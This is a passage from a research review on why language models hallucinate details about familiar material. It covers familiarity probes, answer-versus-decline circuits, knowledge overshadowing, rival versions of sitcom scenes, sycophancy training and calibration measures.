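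Brzezinka trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate famous names from invented ones using the model's activations from before it began its answer. The table gives the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen famous name gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen invented one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The other columns count the famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were right. Another model graded the answers, once strictly and once more leniently, allowing omissions and cut-off sentences.

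| Bielik version | Famous vs. invented athletes (AUROC) | All five answers right, strict | All five answers right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A probe could detect familiarity almost perfectly in even the smallest model, while reliability improved greatly with size. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship title that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The probe separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well, so it was not simply detecting odd-looking names.

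Bielik almost never acted on this signal. Across 2,520 answers about athletes, 1,680 of them about obscure or invented people, the four models declined twice and hedged once, and they wrote confident biographies of invented athletes. The request for a one-sentence answer may have discouraged them from declining, but it did not rule it out. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

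Not all models, therefore, have the default tendency to decline that Lindsey and colleagues describe. Bielik has a familiarity signal, but the signal seems to have little influence on whether it answers, perhaps partly because its training rewarded guessing. Recognition can't explain why such a model answers, since it answers everything. Unfamiliar subjects are then the riskiest by both measures of error, because nearly every answer about an invented person is false.

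### Does familiarity cause errors?

Models are generally more accurate on familiar subjects, so familiarity can't simply be a cause of error. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), Brzezinka tested 12 models on 240 invented names and 1,200 real Polish people and cities, with the real ones grouped by Polish Wikipedia page views. On a subset of these, 6% of Bielik 11B's answers were correct for the least viewed tenth, compared with 68% for the most viewed tenth. The model's familiarity score also rose with popularity.

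Familiarity helped to predict errors in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and category. This adjustment matters because popularity could explain both trends, since a famous person appears more often in the training data. The Qwen3 14B result is weaker evidence because that model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 real subjects.

The familiarity account is narrower in claiming that recognition makes some models more willing to answer, even when they lack the detail. Familiarity can therefore raise the attempt rate while lowering errors per answer, as in the invented example with three books. Bielik's attempt rate is already close to 100%, so only the reduction in errors per answer remains.

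Brzezinka isolated the effect of familiarity on willingness to answer by steering Gemma-4-12B, the only model in the second study that declined. Without steering, it declined questions about 24% of well-known athletes, 81% of obscure ones and 64% of invented ones. When Brzezinka pushed its activations toward familiarity, it declined none and invented fluent biographies instead. Pushing them the other way made it decline questions about every well-known athlete. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal and often made the output incoherent, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

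This shows that a familiarity direction can control whether Gemma answers, but not that it normally does, because the intervention also acted on every word of the answer as Gemma generated it. Gemma declined to answer 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. The study did not include books, so it is unclear whether Gemma would decline questions about novels as often as those about people or as rarely as those about cities.

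### Errors that resemble recall

Even when a model recognises a name, its activations might reflect that it lacks a detail. Ferrando and colleagues found a modest signal of this in an earlier Gemma model. The signal, which also responds to text about unknown or undisclosed information, predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, with an AUROC of 0.73.

Such traces are weakest when a model gives a wrong answer that is strongly associated with a familiar subject. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual statements. They illustrate two kinds of error with birthplaces. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which is wrong but strongly associated with him. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston might say she was born in Portland, which has no particular connection to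 her.

To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. The table shows results for the least and most popular of three groups of subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

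| Popularity of subject | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Total errors fell by about half, from 95% to 48%, but associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors (1 ÷ 95) to 29% (14 ÷ 48). Errors about popular subjects were therefore more often associated errors, which draw on real knowledge of the subject, as one would also expect with a half-remembered book. The test did not count abstentions, so it can't show how familiarity affects how often the model attempts an answer.

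Associated errors were much harder to detect than unassociated ones. Probes that read Llama's activations separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.91–0.93, compared with only 0.58–0.69 for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Their argument is partly circular, because they sorted the errors by how much the answer depended on the name. However, associated errors also resembled correct answers on measurements not used for sorting, such as the effect of disrupting the activations at the name.

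### The contest between answering and declining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* examines the decision at the point where a model is about to produce its first word. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before choosing a token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The researchers divided the tokens into those that typically begin a refusal, such as the start of "I don't know", and all the others. They then calculated a margin for each prompt *x*:

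Δ(*x*) = (highest logit among answering tokens) − (highest logit among declining tokens).

The model favors answering when the margin is zero or more and declining when it is negative. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on a question with no known answer. Since a difference in logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, the leading answering token was *e*^3.25 ≈ 26 times as probable as the leading declining token. The sign of the margin matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

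On unanswerable questions, the margin usually shifted away from answering, but often not far enough. It still favored an answer on an average of 27% of these questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much each of the models' components contributed to the margin and found that a small share, typically about 5%, had most of the influence on the decision. Components that favored answering tended to act in earlier layers. Even when a model eventually declined, its margin rose through roughly the first 80% of the layers before falling sharply. When it wrongly answered, the margin rose until about 90% of the way through, and the late correction was too small to reverse the decision.

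The researchers tested this by amplifying each group of components on separate test questions. Amplifying the declining components up to threefold reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not eliminate wrongful answers, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold nearly eliminated wrongful refusals.

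Removing the components that favor answering made models switch from declining to answering far more often than the reverse. It also made them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These components evidently also carry information about whether an answer is possible, so they do more than outweigh a weaker tendency to decline.

This account also differs from the one for Haiku, in which declining is the default and familiarity suppresses it. The two studies used different models, questions and methods, and both could be right about the models they tested. The results for Gemma-4-12B partly fit both accounts, because its refusals responded to a familiarity direction in the middle layers and to a separate refusal direction in layers near the end.

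The questions in Nguyen and colleagues' study either had no definitive answer or came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the necessary information. None concerned half-remembered books. The 27% figure doesn't apply here because the study explicitly excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, and *The Savage Detectives* does say who visited Salvatierra. The study's finding that a model can register a reason to decline and still answer because other influences are stronger may still apply. With a half-remembered book, the reason to decline may be even weaker, because the question looks like one the model can answer.

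### Using internal signals to make a model decline

If developers can read these signals before a model answers, they could use them to make it decline or search for a source. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the components they had identified. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did. It also cut wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. But these figures measure whether the choice to answer was appropriate, not whether the answer was correct.

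Making a model decline to answer more often can prevent errors, but it can also lose many correct answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that checks each token for signs of an invented name, date or citation. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of questions and got fewer than 30% of those right, so it answered more than half of all questions wrongly. When the probe was allowed to replace suspect answers with "I don't know", the remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

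Obeso and colleagues also warn that many false statements link real entities in the wrong way and so contain no invented name to detect. ChatGPT's claim that García Madero went along to see Salvatierra is one such error, because both characters are in the novel. The probe may catch some of these errors, but it was not designed for them.

Training a model to decline has the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to decline questions where it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it declined 82% of those where it had previously made an unassociated error, but only 28% of those where it had made an associated one. It also declined 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not separate associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for them to only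 33%.

Brzezinka's second study tested a gate that lets a model answer only when its familiarity score for the subject is high enough. One way to score such a gate is to admit subjects from most to least familiar and average the error rate along the way, so lower scores are better. For Bielik 11B, the familiarity gate scored 0.701, while admitting subjects in random order would give about 0.84. Sampling five answers and measuring how much they disagreed scored 0.697, but that requires the model to answer first. The study also reports scores of 0.662 for a familiarity gate and 0.606 for one based only on page views. By the study's own convention, the page-view gate did better, although the study describes the familiarity gate as outperforming it.

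A familiarity gate withholds more answers about obscure subjects, including the few that would have been right, and Brzezinka lists this unequal coverage as a risk. The first Bielik study found that activations distinguish obscure athletes from invented ones much less well than they distinguish famous athletes from either. A gate might therefore respond to a little-known novelist much as it would to an invented one. Sending such questions to a search tool would do less harm than refusing them. But if the gate responds mainly to the title of a famous novel, it will let through a question about a scene the model never stored.

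## Where do the wrong details come from?

When a model answers a question about a scene it has not stored, it must still produce some detail, and that detail is rarely random. When ChatGPT described the visit to Amadeo Salvatierra, it wrongly added García Madero, who does travel with Belano and Lima elsewhere in the novel. Such details often come from a rival version, a wrong account that the model produces instead of the true one because it is repeated more often or better fits the character or setting. The true detail may be missing from the model's memory, or it may be stored too weakly for the model to produce it over the wrong one.

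### How one fact hides another

In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for one form of this competition, in which a question contains several conditions and the model's answer fits the dominant one but ignores another. They measured the effect in a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). In its opening example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answers "Kim Jong Un". He is famous and North Korean, but "singer" had too little influence on the answer.

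To study this under controlled conditions, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Each frequent statement had a rarer counterpart that shared most of its tokens but led to a different answer. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives the rarer prompt and gives the frequent answer. Its relative rate is

R = HR ÷ RR,

where HR is how often the model gives the frequent answer to the rarer prompt, and RR is how often it gives that answer to the prompt it belongs to. In an invented example, a model that gives the frequent answer to 95% of the frequent prompts and 38% of the rarer ones has an R of 0.4.

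The rate rose with three quantities. P is the number of frequent statements divided by the number of rarer ones. L is the length of the shared and distinguishing words together, divided by the length of the distinguishing words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" sets the question apart from its rival, so L is (6 + 1) ÷ 1 = 7. S is the size of the model. The fitted formulas are

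R(P) = α log(P/P_c), R(L) = β log(L/L_c), R(S) = γ log(S/S_c),

where the Greek letters and the values marked *c* are constants. Multiplying a quantity by a given factor therefore always adds the same amount to the error rate. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 in popularity does as much damage as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The formulas can only hold over a limited range, because a straight line would eventually pass 100%.

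Zhang and colleagues then used the trends from random tokens to predict errors in models they had fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%. Nobody can make the same prediction for a novel, since that would require counting every true and false account of a scene in the training data.

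The effect of length is easier to see in released models. When a prompt said that the cat in Schrödinger's box was dead from the start, GPT-4o correctly gave it a 0% chance of being alive when the box was opened. When a longer prompt described the experiment in more detail, with the cat still dead from the start, GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the famous version. This is a single example, but it suggests that a model could miss the one word that matters in a long question full of familiar elements.

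The finding about model size depends on when in training overshadowing is measured. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked it throughout training instead of only at the end. Overshadowing appeared, persisted for a while and then faded. Larger models began to overshadow rare facts earlier, but they also recovered faster. Huang and colleagues explain that once a model has learned the frequent facts, the rare ones account for more of its remaining errors, so training increasingly corrects them. Their models had up to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on the same rare facts in every pass through the data. If a minor scene from a novel appears only once or twice in training, a model may never recover.

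### Names from better-known books

The name cloze test of 571 works of fiction provides direct evidence of what fills a gap in a model's memory of a book. Chang and colleagues checked whether wrong guesses tended to be names from books that the model had memorized. They took the tenth of the books with the highest GPT-4 scores and the tenth with the lowest, and compiled two equally large lists of the names most closely associated with each group. They then looked at the errors on all the other books and calculated

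log-odds = log(share of errors naming someone on the memorized list ÷ share naming someone on the unmemorized list).

A value of zero would mean that wrong guesses came equally often from both lists. It was 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.37 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these correspond to ratios of about 3.8 and 3.9, so the models wrongly offered a name from a memorized book almost four times as often as one from an unmemorized book. When the researchers shuffled the names between the lists at random, differences this large almost never occurred.

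The ratio shows that memorizing one book can affect errors about another, as with ChatGPT's "Aragorn" answers on *The Silmarillion*. It does not measure what share of all errors came from memorized books, because many wrong guesses may have been on neither list.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found evidence against the idea that models simply prefer famous names. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two similar scientists except for one fact that rules out one of them. In their example, a model must decide whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The words "special relativity" may make it more likely to answer Einstein despite the "not".

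Models chose wrongly on 2.50% to 37.23% of questions when given only the two names and the description. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, no error rate exceeded 3.38%, and six of the eight model settings produced no errors. The models could evidently compare the candidates when the prompt supplied the facts.

Many of these errors occurred even though the model could correctly state the relevant facts. The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little thinking, answered both questions correctly for 76.34% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those cases. That accounts for about 424 of its 699 errors. In every setting, the model got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.50% of the error cases.

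In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fame caused them. Claude's error rate was 17.40% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34.19% otherwise. Hu and colleagues conclude that the competition comes from particular associations, such as a link between a scientist and an award, rather than from fame. A model also tends to have more information about famous people, which helps it rule them out. The two studies can both be right, because the name cloze required a guess even when the model may have had no information about who the true character was.

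Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that appear more often in training data, but they could not measure those frequencies. In their mathematical account, they assume that the description in the prompt does not change which candidate the model ranks as more plausible. This assumption can't be generally true, since the models usually chose correctly.

The same association can lead to a right answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Barack Obama's link with Chicago, where he taught law but was not born.

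Some evidence also suggests that the true answer is often close behind the wrong one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) measured how high the first token of the true answer ranked when two small open models and their base versions were nearly certain of a wrong answer. For commonly known facts, it was among the top five candidates in about half of cases. For obscure facts, its median rank was between 16 and 42, and in over 34% of cases it was not in the top 100. The first token is an imperfect guide because many wrong answers can begin the same way as the right one. Still, the difference is what one would expect if errors about familiar subjects came more often from competing answers and errors about obscure ones from missing knowledge.

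### One stable version or many

Repetition is not the only thing that makes a rival version strong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some training sets the errors were random. In others, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then measured

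share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)].

A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, so it favored the truth somewhat. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, so it showed no preference for the truth. Smaller models didn't favor the truth in either case. One false rule that was constructed differently was an exception. It produced a score of 55.6%, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

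If the arithmetic result also holds for novels, a model might partly filter out scattered mistakes about a plot but learn a single popular mistake as readily as the truth. The false arithmetic solutions were only as frequent as the correct ones, while a popular misconception about a book can be far more frequent than the true account.

By the same reasoning, a story that circulates in many versions should be harder to memorize. Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual in Name Only?*, gave GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 the titles of known works and asked each for a 2,000-word story in Urdu with a Pakistani setting. All three reproduced the plot of "The Tortoise and the Hare", with the highest possible score for plot overlap. None reproduced "The Fool Donkey", which has many variants in South Asia and elsewhere. Adeeba and colleagues suggest that the models memorized "The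 Tortoise and the Hare", which has one stable plot, but that no single version of "The Fool Donkey" was common enough to dominate.

This explanation is reasonable, but the study had only four fables, and the donkey story may also just be less common in training data. The prompt asked for a story, not a retelling, so a new plot was not a mistake. Still, when a model seems to have no stored plot, it can apparently take its content from the title. Ismat Chughtai's "The Quilt" uses its title as a metaphor for hidden desire between women, but Qwen wrote about an actual quilt and used the word 35 times.

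### The polygraph in *Seinfeld*

The most detailed study of a single rival version concerns "The Beard", a 1995 episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*. Jerry is too embarrassed to admit to his girlfriend, a police officer, that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*. She arranges a polygraph test, and he fails it. His friend George only gives advice: "It's not a lie if you believe it." But George is the show's habitual liar, and other characters joke in the episode that he is the one who could beat a polygraph, so he is a likely person to substitute for Jerry as the one who takes the test.

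In *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* (July 2026), the blogger shubhamg described sending Claude Opus 4.8 a hurried, typo-filled message about the episode. The message correctly said that Jerry did not want people to know he liked the show, but Opus replied that the character was George. It gave George a police officer girlfriend named Gwen and attributed George's famous line to Jerry. Gwen is one of Jerry's girlfriends in a different episode. The answer is internally consistent, because if George is taking the test, someone else has to advise him.

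To find out how often this happened, shubhamg made about 2,250 calls to Anthropic's models outside the chat app, which made it possible to switch off web search and repeat the same question. The study had three ways of asking about a fact:

- A cold question makes no claim, such as which character takes the polygraph.
- A correct premise states the true version, to see whether the model contradicts a user who is right.
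- A lure premise states the tempting false version, to see whether the model simply agrees.

The table shows how often models were wrong about the polygraph. The last three columns count the times a model "corrected" a user whose premise was right. Some versions added the chat app's system prompt, the standing instructions that users do not see.

| Model | Cold question | Untidy message | Untidy, with app instructions | Tidied, with app instructions |
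|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 1 of 180 | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Opus 5 | 7 of 90 | 2 of 30 (7%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Fable 5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 5 of 36 | 5 of 36 (14%) | 0 of 36 | 8 of 36 (22%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 (11%) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 36 (all declined) | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

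The samples are small, but the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the untidy message is too large to be chance. The 95% confidence intervals for their error rates are roughly 46–78% and 2–21%, respectively. Fable 5's interval is 0–11%, which overlaps Opus 5's, but across all three versions of the message, Opus 5 made eight errors in 90 attempts and Fable 5 made none.

Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on cold questions. It made six of its seven errors in 25 attempts with the least thinking, and none in 45 attempts with medium or high thinking. On the untidy message, more thinking did not help either model.

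Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Haiku 4.5 wrongly corrected the user on the untidy message, but they responded differently to the cold question. Sonnet named George 20 times and Elaine 16 times, and never Jerry, the correct answer. When the untidy message mentioned Jerry, Sonnet went along with it in 31 of 36 cases and declined in the other five, so it appeared accurate only because it agreed with a user who happened to be right. Haiku gave the correct version 19 times with the untidy message and declined 17 times. Both models seem to have lacked the fact, but on the cold question Sonnet invented a scene, while Haiku declined every time.

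The rival version differed between models. When Sonnet 5 wrongly corrected the user, it never put George in the story. It used Elaine or Kramer and placed the scene in real episodes with other plots, such as "The Bizarro Jerry". If George's reputation as a liar fully explained the rival version, Sonnet 5 should have used him too.

Even correct answers contained invented details. Opus 5 named the police officer Celia, Gretchen or Gail, though her name is Cathy Tierney. Across the study, models attributed George's line to Jerry, Kramer, Elaine and, once, Jerry's mother. Fable 5 always identified the right test-taker, but one of its answers wrongly included Kramer coaching him. Someone who checks only the main fact could easily accept the false details too.

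### Checking instead of remembering

In another test, the models could use a web search tool, and shubhamg recorded whether they called it or began to answer. The tool never returned any results, so the test measured only the decision to search. Each model had 48 attempts.

| Model | Chose to search | Answered from memory | Wrong from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 3 | 45 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 13 | 35 | 0 |
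| Opus 5 | 15 | 33 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0 | – |

Opus 4.8 was wrong in 40% of the answers it gave from memory, or 37.5% of all attempts. Sonnet 4.6 got every cold question wrong without the search tool, but it always searched when it could. In ordinary use, it could therefore seem to remember an episode it had just looked up.

More thinking led some models to check more often. Without the app's instructions, Opus 5 searched in 8% of attempts with little thinking and 100% with a lot. With the instructions, it searched in only 17% of attempts even with a lot of thinking. On the untidy message, Opus 4.8 made 19 wrongful corrections in 30 attempts without the instructions and 14 in 30 with them, but that difference could be chance.

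### Facts that resisted error

The effect of untidy wording depended on the topic. In a further test, shubhamg asked about facts in both careful and confused wording, always with a correct premise. Confused wording raised the rate of wrongful corrections about the polygraph from one in eight to five in eight, but the model made none about five well-established facts with either wording. The confused messages also contained a small deliberate mistake, which the model detected almost every time for the established facts but only once in eight attempts for the polygraph.

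Most other facts did not produce this kind of error either. In a test of eight facts with three models, all 18 failures concerned three sitcom scenes. Only one of 15 further questions about fiction produced a clear failure of this kind, and the models correctly answered every question about who killed a character. Accounts of famous deaths are presumably repeated so often that no other version is common enough to replace them.

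The best additional evidence for a rival version is a scene from *Arrested Development*. George Michael burns down the family's banana stand with the blessing of his father, Michael, who later has a famous line about burning it down. When the user described this correctly, 11 of 16 responses contradicted the user and stated that Michael had acted alone. The wording of the question made no difference in this case.

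These results have serious limits. One person wrote the questions and ran the study, all the systematic tests used one company's models, and the effect of untidy wording depends largely on the polygraph. Newer models have come out since. Claude models, mostly Fable 5, did much of the grading, and the author spot-checked it. Their grading replaced an automatic method that took the first name that appeared in a response as its answer, which had produced about ten false findings. The same automatic method later counted 12 of Sonnet 5's 13 wrongful corrections as correct because it checked only for the names Jerry and George.

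The study also lacks a comparison between facts with a tempting rival and facts without one, which would best test its explanation. It had a set of facts without rivals, but shubhamg never ran it. Nobody counted how often the George version appears in training data, either. The study therefore shows that Opus 4.8 tended towards a particular wrong version, but not that repetition or George's reputation caused this.

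### A habit of correcting users

Memory may not be the only cause. Developers train assistants to resist sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whatever they say, and this could produce a habit of correcting people. Shubhamg believes that this habit, not memory, makes these answers confident. Some responses announced a correction and then agreed with everything the user had said. One model plainly stated an official finding about the sinking of the *Empress of Ireland* when the user had not mentioned it, but when the user stated the finding first, the model disputed it or asked for a source in all five attempts.

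Training can have this effect. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested three open models on 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly. After each wrong answer, the user tentatively suggested the right one. Models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted it in 27.4% to 46.7% of cases, compared with 60.9% to 75.2% for models prompted to reason step by step. These were small, older models, and the comparison does not include the original models without either treatment.

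However, current models do not correct users indiscriminately. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models wrongly criticized only 24 of 4,400 valid requests for recommendations (0.55%), although they missed about half of the faulty ones. In *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), models answering questions about images corrected true statements only about 1% of the time. Both tests supplied the relevant information, so the models did not have to rely on memory. The results are evidence against a general habit of correcting users, but models may still have a habit of doing so only when their memory is uncertain.

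A habit of correcting users also can't explain errors made when there is nothing to correct. Sonnet 4.6 put George or Elaine in the chair on every cold question, and Opus 4.8 told the George version at least once when asked only to describe the plot. The wrong scene must come from what the models have stored or can construct. The habit could explain why a model uses that scene to contradict a user. That would fit Opus 4.8, which almost always named Jerry when asked directly. But shubhamg's untidy messages all made a claim about the episode, so we can't use them to separate the effect of confused wording from the effect of having a user to correct. An equally untidy question that made no claim would help separate the two.

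## Does a model's confidence track its accuracy on familiar material?

Wrong details about a book would do less harm if the model were visibly less sure of them. Whether the model is less sure depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) explains the idea with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

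A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about a novel. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 of those right (75%). It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right (60%). Then

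ECE = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.75| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09.

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but a model with an ECE of zero can still be badly calibrated on individual texts. Suppose a model answers equally many questions about two books, one it has stored well and one it half-remembers. It gets 90% right on the first and 50% right on the second, and is 70% confident in every answer. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so its ECE is zero, even though it is 20 points underconfident about the first book and 20 points overconfident about the second.

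Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a low ECE doesn't mean the model is usually right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal successor to their 2025 paper, that a model could be wrong every time and still score zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

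### Where the confidence figure comes from

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is token probability, the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Some researchers use only the first token, and others average over all of them. These probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models. They also depend on both wording and content. A model might divide its probability between "García Madero" and "Juan García Madero" and look unsure, although both name the same character.

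Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. Neither method can detect an error that the model makes every time.

The third source is the model's own words. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or they can look for hedges it adds unprompted, such as "I think". Most users see only the hedges. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was thus a slight sign of error, but it separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

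Sadi and colleagues also removed the key name from each question, turning one about Geronimo's tribe into "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers and 22.3% of the wrong answers to full questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging. At first, the two raters agreed only moderately on hedging. They reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

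Different measures of confidence can give conflicting results for the same model. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B's token probabilities were better calibrated than its stated confidence. But prompting the model to state its confidence, while explaining the consequences of errors, worked better for choosing which answers to withhold.

Training as an assistant can also distort token probabilities. GPT-4's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred responses.

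### Popular answers and popular subjects

A model could be overconfident because the subject is famous, because the wrong answer is famous, or because the two often appear together. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tried to separate these explanations. They asked six older models who directed a film and who performed a song, and asked three of them where a basketball player was born. They measured how famous a person, place or work is by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and how often a subject and an answer appear together by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

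The models' wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.765, based on token probabilities. The table shows how strongly each factor correlated with confidence among wrong answers, after adjusting for the other two. Each range covers the models tested.

| Factor | Films | Songs | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the subject | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.11 | 0.16 to 0.17 |
| Popularity of the model's answer | −0.11 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
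| Association of subject and answer | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer that was closely associated with the subject, such as a film's producer instead of its director. The fame of the film or song hardly mattered. But for basketball players, fame had a modest effect and association had none. Ni and colleagues attribute this to how rarely Wikipedia mentions players and cities together, which leaves little variation to measure.

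If novels resemble films in this respect, placing García Madero in a scene with his usual companions is the kind of error a model would make confidently.

Ni and colleagues also conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the true ones, or more closely associated with the subject. Their figures for ChatGPT support the claim about popularity only in some areas. The typical wrong birthplace had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true one, but the typical wrong director had pages in 5 languages, compared with 21.

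When the researchers added these measures of popularity and association to the confidence estimates, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050. The models' own probabilities evidently left out much of the information that simple counts provide about an answer's reliability.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and grouped the responses by the popularity of the option each model chose. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in every group, but accuracy fell from 45% when the chosen option was obscure to 3% when it was popular.

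Much of that fall comes from how the researchers built the test. Most of the correct answers were obscure, and in several versions the researchers chose wrong options that were more popular than the right one. A popular choice was therefore usually wrong, whatever led the model to choose it. Comparing accuracy on the same questions with different wrong options is more informative. When every wrong option was more popular than the right answer, four of the open models scored between 0.1 points lower and 4.3 points higher than with randomly chosen options. More capable models scored lower with the popular options. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. Popular wrong answers can evidently mislead strong models, but these drops are far smaller than the fall from 45% to 3%.

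Neither study measures calibration separately for well-known, middling and obscure subjects, so the evidence does not show where overconfidence is greatest. It could be greatest for obscure subjects, because models get those wrong most often, or for middling ones, if confidence rises with familiarity sooner than accuracy does. Cheang and colleagues found that errors closely associated with a subject are hard to distinguish from correct answers, which gives some support to the second possibility, but they measured internal activity, not calibration.

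### Certain and wrong about a known fact

A model can also be confidently wrong about a fact it gets right under other conditions. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They counted a fact as known if a model gave exactly the right answer in all six attempts, one with its most probable output and five with some randomness.

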